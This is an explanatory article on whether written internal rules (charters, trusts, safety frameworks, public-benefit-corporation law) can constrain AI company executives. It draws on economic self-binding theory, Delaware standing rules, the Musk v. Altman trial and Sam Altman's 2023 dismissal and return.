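# Can written internal rules bind the executives of AI companies?

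## What are these rules, and what would it mean for one to bind?

AI companies have adopted written rules that limit, at least on paper, what their own leaders can do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, in 2018. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. In September 2023 Anthropic also published the first safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it must do if a model has them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March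 2026.

People disagree about whether these rules change what executives do. Some think the rules are too easy to rewrite to have much effect. Others think the rules have already delayed releases and forced companies to build safeguards. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the word "binding" in different ways.

### The people and the documents

Stockholders own a corporation and elect its directors, who form the board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Executives run the company day to day, which in an AI company includes making most decisions about training and releasing models.

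Directors of an ordinary corporation owe duties that push them toward financial return. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance that return against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

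In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter to explain the difference. Elon Musk's offer was so far above the company's value that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed other things, but the decision would still have been theirs.

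Trustees hold property or a power for a purpose other than their own gain. Anthropic's trustees use a single share, called Class T, to elect a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders control another single share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Dario Amodei, one of the seven, is also chief executive, a director and a large stockholder. An executive may therefore have a say in amending a rule that is supposed to restrain them.

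The rules themselves sit in several kinds of document, and these differ a good deal in who can change them.

| Document | What it contains | Who writes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | The company's aims, in general terms | Founders or executives | The company's leaders, at will |
| Certificate of incorporation | Share classes, voting rights and legal purpose | Founders at first, later the board | The board and a majority of the voting stock, plus any class whose consent the law or the certificate requires |
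| Trust agreement | The trustees' powers and how they take and leave office | The company and its lawyers, with the trustees | Whoever the agreement names |
| Board resolution | A recorded decision of the directors | The board | A later majority of the board |
| Safety framework | Tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that follow | Executives and staff, in some companies with board approval | The company, by whatever procedure it has set itself |
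| Agreement with a regulator | Conditions the company accepts, often so that officials will not go to court | The company and the regulator | Both sides together |

Lawyers also use "the charter" to mean the certificate of incorporation, a legal document filed with a state. The OpenAI Charter is a separate statement of principles. OpenAI's main agreement with regulators dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set the conditions on which they would not oppose its change of structure.

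Even within one company, some rules are much harder to amend than others. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, read the certificate as it stood before the share sale and found that converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required both the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Anthropic revises its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), much faster. Version 3.0 came out on February 24, 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on July 8.

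### Three meanings of "binding"

A person who calls a rule binding may mean that a court would enforce it, that it settles decisions in practice, or that it will outlast the people who wrote it. A rule often has some of these properties but not others.

The public purpose in a PBC's certificate has legal force, but a duty to balance three interests gives a judge little basis for deciding whether the company should have released a particular model in March or in June. A safety framework can affect decisions without having legal force. Anthropic (2026) describes its own as a "voluntary framework", but if the engineers, the board and the chief executive all treat its requirements as settled, those requirements can delay a launch by months without any court action. Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", appeared prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale and had no legal force, but that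 alone does not show whether it ever stopped a project.

Durability is a separate matter. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders' controlling share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiration date. Anthropic's lawyers designed the Trust's power to outlast the founders, but it restrains executives only if it is used.

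The practical sense of "binding" matters most for executives' conduct. In this sense, a rule binds if it changes a decision executives would otherwise have made, because breaking, reinterpreting or amending it would be worse for them than obeying it. Legal force and durability matter because they can make those alternatives worse.

### When obedience is evidence

The definition gives a test for any episode: did the rule change a decision that executives wanted to make differently?

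A long record of compliance often doesn't show whether a rule binds. Suppose a company promises to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and then does so for three years. If the executives fear such weapons, or want to reassure customers, they would have run the same tests without the promise. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's public purpose comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

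The RSP's old pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards were in place, shows why it is hard to tell whether a rule binds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment" on this point. Williams and Freund still thought it unlikely that Anthropic would have paused, pointing to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Compliance in years when the promise was easy to keep could not have shown whether Anthropic would keep it when that was hard.

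What executives finally did isn't enough to show what they wanted. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek explains why in discussing the political theorist Jon Elster, the main modern writer on self-binding. Verbeek reports that, for Elster, an agent prefers one option to another if and only if she picks it when offered both. Read strictly, this means that executives who followed a rule preferred to follow it, so we can't tell obedience from agreement. More useful evidence would be a launch date set before the decision, a request for an exemption, an internal message, or later testimony under oath.

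A record with no refusals is also hard to interpret. Executives who know that the board will refuse a request may never make it, so a rule that constrains them can leave the same record as one that has no effect.

### Why anyone would tie their own hands

The standard explanation for why executives would write rules that constrain themselves comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always picks the best policy for the moment can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. For example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, its best remaining option is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays. A law against building would have avoided the expense. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best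 at the outset is no longer the one the planner wants to carry out when the time comes.

For two periods the algebra is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and S the social good, which depends on all four. People look ahead, so x₁ is a function X₁(π₁, π₂) that includes the later policy, and x₂ is a function X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A planner who decides afresh in the second period takes x₁ as given and picks π₂ so that

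(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A planner who could fix π₂ at the start would pick it so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The added term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do early. It is zero only if nobody acts on expectations or if people's early actions don't affect S.

A promise to hold back a dangerous model raises a similar problem. The promise benefits the company most when it is made, because safety-minded engineers take jobs there and officials may hold off on regulation. By the time the model is ready, the company has already received much of that benefit, and release can look best even to executives whose values have not changed. Kydland and Prescott said explicitly that their argument did not require policymakers to be "stupid or evil". They recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and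 procedures that make the rules slow to change. For example, they suggested that Congress pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years.

Elster works from the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, and so has his crew tie him to the mast and refuse any later order to release him. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster lists what people protect themselves against (passion, changes in their own preferences, time inconsistency) and how they do it (removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or keeping themselves from learning that they exist). Verbeek's formal statement of the core idea is that an agent commits herself by acting now so that her later options are a proper subset of those she would otherwise have had.

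The ropes would have been useless if the crew had obeyed Ulysses's later order to untie him. In the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes Spinoza making the same point about kings, who instruct their judges to disregard royal commands that break established law. A corporate rule likewise needs somebody who will refuse the chief executive's orders to break it.

Elster later came to doubt that constitutions are mainly self-binding. In the preface and acknowledgments of Elster (2000), he credits this change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that political actors only try to bind other people, never themselves. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and added that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Seip's remark fits corporate documents rather well. For example, a share structure that shields founders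 from outside investors binds the investors. It may protect the mission, but it isn't evidence that the founders have limited themselves.

### Who has to agree to a change

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied rulers who borrowed money and then had reason not to repay it. A ruler can win lenders' trust by building a record of good behavior, or by accepting constraints that prevent him from reneging. North and Weingast argued that reputation tends to fail when it is most needed. A king fighting a war for survival cares little about future loans, and the one-time gain from default looks large. The English Crown took a forced loan of £111,891 in 1604–05, nominally for a year, and still owed more than £20,000 of it in December 1609.

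After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented the people with wealth to lose. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast took this as a sign that lenders now believed the Crown's promises.

Other scholars have questioned how widely this lesson applies. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argued that adding people with a veto makes promises more credible only under some structures of partisan interest. A veto adds little if its holder shares the ruler's aims. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson raised a more basic difficulty in *Parchment and Politics*. If courts and legislatures hold rulers to their promises, we still need to explain why rulers do not override those institutions. Whether a trust or safety committee can bind an AI company's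 executives therefore depends partly on who appoints its members, who can abolish it, and whether its members want the same things as the executives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, for instance, concluded from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

### The case for rules that can change

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026), a professor of international relations at Oxford, recounts asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Directors face a similar question when a chief executive asks the board to relax a safety rule, because the executive may be giving in to temptation or may have learned that the rule was a mistake.

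Companies write these rules for models that do not exist yet, so mistakes are likely. A rule may require an expensive safeguard against a danger that turns out to be minor while a worse one goes unaddressed. Rigid triggers can also distort judgment. Anthropic argued that its old RSP gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold (the level of a dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards), because reaching it would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. Williams and Freund largely accepted the company's reasoning and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that nobody would follow.

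This argument supports allowing amendments more strongly than it supports letting executives make them alone. Kydland and Prescott allowed for quicker changes in emergencies, though they also thought that ignorance of how the economy works was a reason to prefer simple, steady rules to discretion. Under the English settlement, the Crown could still seek new terms for its agreements, but it had to persuade people who stood to lose from bad ones. An AI company could similarly require that any amendment have an independent body's consent, a public explanation and a waiting period.

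### What it costs to get out of a rule

A simple inequality, offered only as an illustration, ties these points together. Let G be what executives would lose by obeying a rule on a given occasion. They have three ways out: break the rule, amend it, or reinterpret it so that it no longer applies. Let P be the expected penalty for a breach (the chance of suffering it times its size), A the cost of amendment and R the cost of reinterpretation, all as the executives themselves value them. The rule binds only if

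G < min(P, A, R).

Suppose that obeying means a delay worth $200 million. All the figures below are invented.

| Situation | P | A | R | Cheapest way out | Does the rule bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain fine of $1 million | $1m | $600m | $400m | Pay the fine | No |
| A 50% chance of dismissal, which the chief executive values at a $1 billion loss | $500m | $600m | $400m | Reinterpret, at $400m | Yes |
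| The same threat, but a friendly board will amend the rule | $500m | $20m | $400m | Amend | No |
| The same threat, but executives decide for themselves whether the rule applies | $500m | $600m | $10m | Reinterpret | No |

A severe penalty for breaking a rule does not bind an executive who can avoid the rule in an easier way, so anyone judging the rule has to look for the weakest of the three barriers.

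The costs also depend on circumstances. Part of P is lost trust. If trust is worth $30 million a year and executives value each year at a fraction δ of the one before, losing it permanently costs them 30δ/(1 − δ) million dollars. At δ = 0.9 that is $270 million, enough to outweigh the delay. If the company fears a rival will overtake it within a year or two and δ is 0.5, the loss is $30 million. Competition also raises G. If a safety framework has a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a commitment because of what rival developers do, competition lowers A or R too.

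The penalties also fall on different people. Stockholders bear the fines a company pays, while dismissal falls on one person and does not always reduce that person's wealth. By Lichtenberg's account, Anthropic's co-founders own about 240 million shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 price that Anthropic (2026) announced for its share sale on November 18. Dismissal would reduce their influence over the company far more than their wealth. The threat of dismissal also deters executives only to the extent that they think it likely. If the chief executive in the table puts the chance of dismissal at 10%, P falls to $100 million and the executive goes ahead with the launch.

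## Who can enforce a company's own rules in court?

A lawsuit can add to the consequences of breaking a rule, but only if someone has standing, the legal right to bring that claim. Suppose a public benefit corporation's safety framework requires every model above a certain capability threshold to have a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The chief executive releases such a model without the filter, and so far nobody has been harmed. Eight kinds of people might want to sue.

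| Plaintiff | Most likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| User | Breach of contract, or negligence after an injury | The contract may not mention the framework, and there is no injury yet |
| Employee | Retaliation, if the company punishes a complaint | The claim concerns the employee's treatment and leaves the release alone |
| Small stockholder | Securities fraud | Needs a specific false statement and a fall in the share price |
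| Large stockholder | Failure to balance profit against the public benefit | Courts defer to directors |
| Director of the PBC | None simply as a director | Can inspect records and vote, but needs stock to sue for the company |
| Trustee of Anthropic's Trust | Enforcement of the Trust's own rights | Those rights mainly concern who sits on the board |
| Donor to a nonprofit parent | Breach of charitable trust | Must prove that the gift carried a condition |
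| Attorney general | Enforcement of a nonprofit's charitable purpose | Has no such claim against a company without a charity in its structure |

### Users and employees

A user's contract with the company is its terms of service. Unless those terms include a promise to follow the safety framework, the missing filter doesn't breach the contract. Federal courts also require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, and unease about a release doesn't count. If somebody later used the model in an attack, the victims could sue for negligence and offer the framework as evidence of the precautions the company thought reasonable. They would still have to prove that the attacker's use of the model caused the harm.

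If the company fires an engineer for reporting the missing filter, the engineer may have a legal claim over the firing. Winning could get the engineer lost wages or their job back, but the model would stay on the market. Many employees of AI companies also own stock, and those who do are in the same position as other stockholders if they want to challenge the release itself.

### Stockholders and the duty to balance

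Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's board to balance profit against other interests. A board that considered only stockholders' returns before a dangerous release would seem to be in breach. But under the same section, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. The board should consider people living near a laboratory that a terrorist might copy, but those people cannot sue if it fails to.

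Under section 367, stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue to enforce its balancing requirement if they together hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Open Casebook notes that Delaware sets no minimum holding for stockholders of ordinary corporations who bring derivative suits, which are brought on the company's behalf and in which any money recovered goes to the company. The older text, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), applied the public benefit corporation minimum only to derivative suits. The present text covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing requirement, so a plaintiff cannot avoid the threshold by describing the injury as personal.

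Listing a large company's shares greatly reduces the stake needed to qualify. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), an Associated Press report, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, when the company was still unlisted. Two percent of that is about $17 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would have qualified with his stake of about $30 billion, but hardly any outsider would. At a listed company worth more than $100 million, the $2 million threshold is lower than the 2% one. At $83 a share, the price Anthropic set for its public sale, 24,097 shares are enough, and 200 people holding $10,000 each could qualify together.

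Those 200 people would then have to overcome the deference that the statute gives directors. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they are informed and disinterested and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Suppose the directors read a memo explaining that the filter would delay the launch by two months and that staff could catch most misuse by monitoring accounts. They discussed it and voted to launch without the filter. A judge who thought they were wrong would still have to let the decision stand.

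Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest under the statute, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A founder with billions of dollars in shares can therefore vote on the balance between profit and safety and keep the statute's protection. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, if a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". Founders who want to bind directors more tightly could therefore write into the certificate that such a failure counts as disloyalty, which would expose directors to personal liability.

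Few of the stockholders who meet the threshold have much reason to sue over an early release, because they profit if the model sells. The statute also gives them limited information to use in a suit. The board must report to stockholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit, but the board picks the objectives and the standards for measuring progress.

### The duty of oversight

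Section 365 protects board decisions, but in the hypothetical case the chief executive may have gone ahead without one. Delaware separately imposes a duty of oversight on directors, also called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they knowingly ignore what the system reports. Because the breach involves bad faith, a company cannot exempt directors from paying damages for it.

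Plaintiffs seldom win these cases, but the Delaware Supreme Court let one go forward in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries contaminated with listeria. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, even though ice cream was all the company made. In 2023 a Delaware judge held in a case about McDonald's that executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

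Catastrophic misuse is arguably as central a risk for an AI company as listeria is for an ice-cream maker. But a board with a safety committee and regular reports would easily pass the first part of the test. The second part would require proof that directors knew about the missing filter and deliberately did nothing. A safety framework can help the plaintiff here, because it generates the memos and test results that show what directors knew. The plaintiff's main difficulty is that successful oversight claims have usually involved violations of law. Delaware courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks, and breaking a voluntary policy looks more like a business risk than a violation of law. A statute such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, weakens that defense.

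A single director who objects to the release has little access to the courts. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director who was not a stockholder bring a derivative suit. Directors can demand the company's books and records, vote against their colleagues, or resign. A majority of the board can have the company sue an executive.

The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors could go to court if the company refused to seat a director they had properly elected. A suit over the balancing duty looks harder, because the Trust's special stock is a single share and the seven co-founders alone hold well over a billion shares. Read literally, section 367 would bar the Trust from suing unless other stockholders joined it, so the Trust's practical remedy is to replace the directors.

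### Suing over the published policy

Federal securities law has no 2% threshold, so a person who bought even a few shares while a false statement was inflating their price can sue for fraud. The statement must be one that a reasonable investor would consider important, the company must have known it was false or been reckless about whether it was true, and the buyer must have lost money when the truth came out.

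Companies usually answer that their statements about ethics and safety were too vague for anyone to rely on, a defense lawyers call puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued the health insurer Cigna after Medicare regulators sanctioned it and its share price fell. They cited general language about integrity in its code of ethics, and annual reports that described its policies and procedures for complying with Medicare's rules. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case, holding that no reasonable investor would have taken such generic statements as an assurance that Cigna was complying.

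Under that reasoning, a company can safely publish "we develop AI responsibly." "We will not release a model above this threshold without a filter" is much more specific, but it is a promise about the future, and a promise is fraudulent only if the company didn't intend to keep it when making it. A company is most exposed when it states a present fact, for example by writing in a safety report that a new model has every safeguard the framework requires. It therefore runs a real risk if it secretly leaves out the filter and reports full compliance, but it has told investors nothing false if it announces an exception or rewrites the framework the week before release.

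Buyers in a public offering have an easier claim, because a company is liable for important false statements in its registration statement even if nobody intended to mislead. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 brought it under that rule. But investors may welcome an early launch, and if the share price rises, they have no loss to recover. When they win, the company or its insurers normally pay. In the previous section's inequality, such suits raise the penalty P for concealing a breach much more than the penalty for the breach itself.

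### Who may enforce a charitable purpose

Charity law gives more weight to a stated purpose, since a nonprofit has no stockholders whose returns could justify departing from it. But a charity's beneficiaries are the public, so no individual has a better claim than any other, and states have mainly left enforcement to their attorneys general. In a ruling of January 15, 2026, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers traced how California came to let other plaintiffs sue (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

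Until 1964, only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charity's mission in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the California Supreme Court allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", including a charity's own trustees. The court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, but it reasoned that trustees are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. It also saw practical problems in leaving enforcement to one public official. A director of the OpenAI Foundation who believed that the majority was betraying the foundation's mission could use this rule, which puts a nonprofit's dissenting director in a stronger position than a public benefit corporation's.

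Donors gained the right to sue later. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an influential 1959 summary of the law, expressly excluded the settlor, the person who creates a trust, from those who could sue to enforce a charitable trust, but the third version, from 2012, expressly includes the settlor. Between the two versions, a California appeals court let a donor sue the foundation that supports UCLA. The donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery on condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet the terms, and claimed that UCLA had failed to appoint a qualified person.

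The donor must also show that a trust exists. A gift to an institution for medical research can create one, but a gift for its general purposes does not. The law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari said in Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting. A donor to OpenAI's nonprofit who wanted to challenge the missing filter would need evidence that the gift depended on such safeguards.

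An attorney general doesn't need a special condition to act. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act on the general purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit, and since October 2025 they can also rely on their restructuring agreements with OpenAI. They would still have to persuade a judge that releasing one model without one filter departed from that purpose, and was not merely a poor judgment about how to serve it. Anthropic has no charity above it, so nobody can bring this kind of claim against it.

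### Musk v. Altman before the trial

Elon Musk made the one major attempt by a private person to hold an AI company to its founding purpose. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million, and left its board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, and it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Musk sued in August 2024. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and keep its work open source. He accused Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, of breaking both conditions, and Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI, of helping them.

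Musk first asked the court to stop OpenAI's conversion while the case was pending, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. Courthouse News reported that she found the emails between the founders too weak to meet the high burden for an injunction, though she disagreed with OpenAI that there was no evidence of commitments. She wrote that if a trust did exist, the balance of fairness would favor Musk. She offered an early trial because of the public interest in the case.

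Musk had asked for that injunction in December, and the court took about three months to rule. A plaintiff trying to stop the release of a model would need an injunction within days, and would have less evidence to support the request.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. She rejected both arguments in the January ruling. Musk had given much of his money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsors legally own the money and only take the donor's advice on where to send it. OpenAI argued that this cut his legal tie to the gifts. The judge answered that the funds had followed his advice, and that a contrary rule would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce. The parties disputed whether he had attached the two conditions, so that question had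 to go to trial. The judge read California law carefully on donors' standing, but she is a federal trial judge, and California's own courts are free to disagree with her.

The lawsuit also revealed private notes that Brockman kept in 2017, when Musk was threatening to stop his funding unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman and Brockman assured him that they would. After a meeting with Musk that November, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

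Notes like these can help show whether people obeyed a rule or simply agreed with it. They show that founders wanted a for-profit company in November 2017 but did not announce one for another sixteen months. The delay may have been due to the promise, Musk's money, or just the time needed to design the new structure and find investors. Nothing in the notes suggests that they feared being taken to court.

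### The trial and the verdict

*Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that Musk gave up his fraud claims shortly before the trial. The claims left for trial were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The judge had already postponed Musk's antitrust and unfair-competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims to a later phase.

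The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The defense replied that Musk's gifts were too general to create a trust, that OpenAI had spent them years earlier, and that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth roughly $200 billion. Altman testified that Musk had never opposed a for-profit company and had at first demanded 90% of it, according to Taha's *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (2026). During the first week, the two sides were still arguing in written briefs over whether OpenAI had "solicited" the gifts within the meaning of a statute Musk relied on, as MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs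 on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) shows.

Jurors heard about the board's 2023 dismissal of Altman, but very little about whether OpenAI's models were safe. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a lawsuit over AI's harm to humanity might come one day, but "that is not this trial".

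The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, counting from when he discovered the wrong or should have. He filed on August 5, 2024, so the cut-offs were August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk had also complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He argued that the change had been gradual, and that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

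On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims were filed too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form. The jury's role was advisory, so the decision was the judge's. She immediately adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that a short written ruling would follow.

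The verdict interrupted a separate hearing on remedies. An expert for Musk had just told the judge that $134 billion of OpenAI's value could be traced to Musk's donations. Musk wanted around $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the for-profit structure undone, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. Any of these remedies would have made the penalty for abandoning a charitable purpose far heavier than any in corporate law.

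OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the outcome substantive because, he said, it meant Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Savitt's description goes further than the jury's finding, which covered only when Musk knew enough to sue. The jury did not decide whether he had waited on purpose, whether his gifts had created a trust, or whether anyone had broken it. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that an appeal also faces a difficulty because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on those.

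Time limits are a particular problem when enforcing a company's founding purpose, because companies tend to move away from it in stages. OpenAI created a subsidiary with capped profits, sold larger and larger stakes in it, and later removed the caps. A donor who sues at the first stage may find that the mission is still largely intact, but waiting until the last stage may be too late. Attorneys general have more time. California's, for example, has ten years to sue over a charitable trust. But by the time of the verdict, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had already accepted OpenAI's new structure, on conditions they had negotiated.

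## Why did Sam Altman return after OpenAI's board dismissed him?

A board can dismiss a chief executive without going to court. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, under rules that gave them unusually broad legal power over the company. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

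### The rules in November 2023

The rules dated mostly from March 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit company. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to the aims of the OpenAI Charter. According to OpenAI (2019), all investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even at the expense of "some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork began with a notice to that effect in a big purple box. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. heise online's *Investments are donations* reported that OpenAI's website later warned investors that they could lose their whole investment and should think of it as a donation.

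Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote. Investors could not replace the board, which, as Fortune (2023) put it, answered to "all of mankind" rather than to shareholders.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (its chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Several other directors had recently left. In sworn testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".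 The board's written powers had not changed during that year, but Sutskever didn't think anyone could use them until those directors left.

### Five days

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed the document dismissing Altman. They announced the dismissal on Friday. Their statement (OpenAI, 2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. It gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit.

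By Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team, according to California Insider. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and supplied the cloud computing that OpenAI needed to train and run its models.

That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The idea had some basis in OpenAI's own rules, because the company had said in 2019 that it would merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race. Sutskever testified that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very quickly. He recalled that the other directors supported the idea much more than he did, Toner most of all. Toner publicly disputed this, saying that she had not arranged the call and that the others had not favored a merger, according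 to Marketing AI Institute.

Trial exhibits show how the board lost the support of Mira Murati, its interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes texts in which Murati said that she had rehired Altman and that D'Angelo knew. On Sunday the directors issued a second statement standing by their decision, and Murati told Nadella she would not sign it. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, and Murati replied, "Directionally very bad." She also told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

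Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. OpenAI's employees wrote to the board, threatening to follow them there unless it reversed its decision. Field counts more than 750 signatures. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg, gives more than 700 out of about 770 employees. By either count, over 90% of the staff signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal four days earlier, also signed.

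Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was arranging to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go through if the company collapsed. Employees could have signed the letter because they admired Altman or because they wanted to sell their shares, so it doesn't show how much of the support was personal loyalty. Sutskever testified that he had not worried that Saturday about losing his own stake, though his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth.

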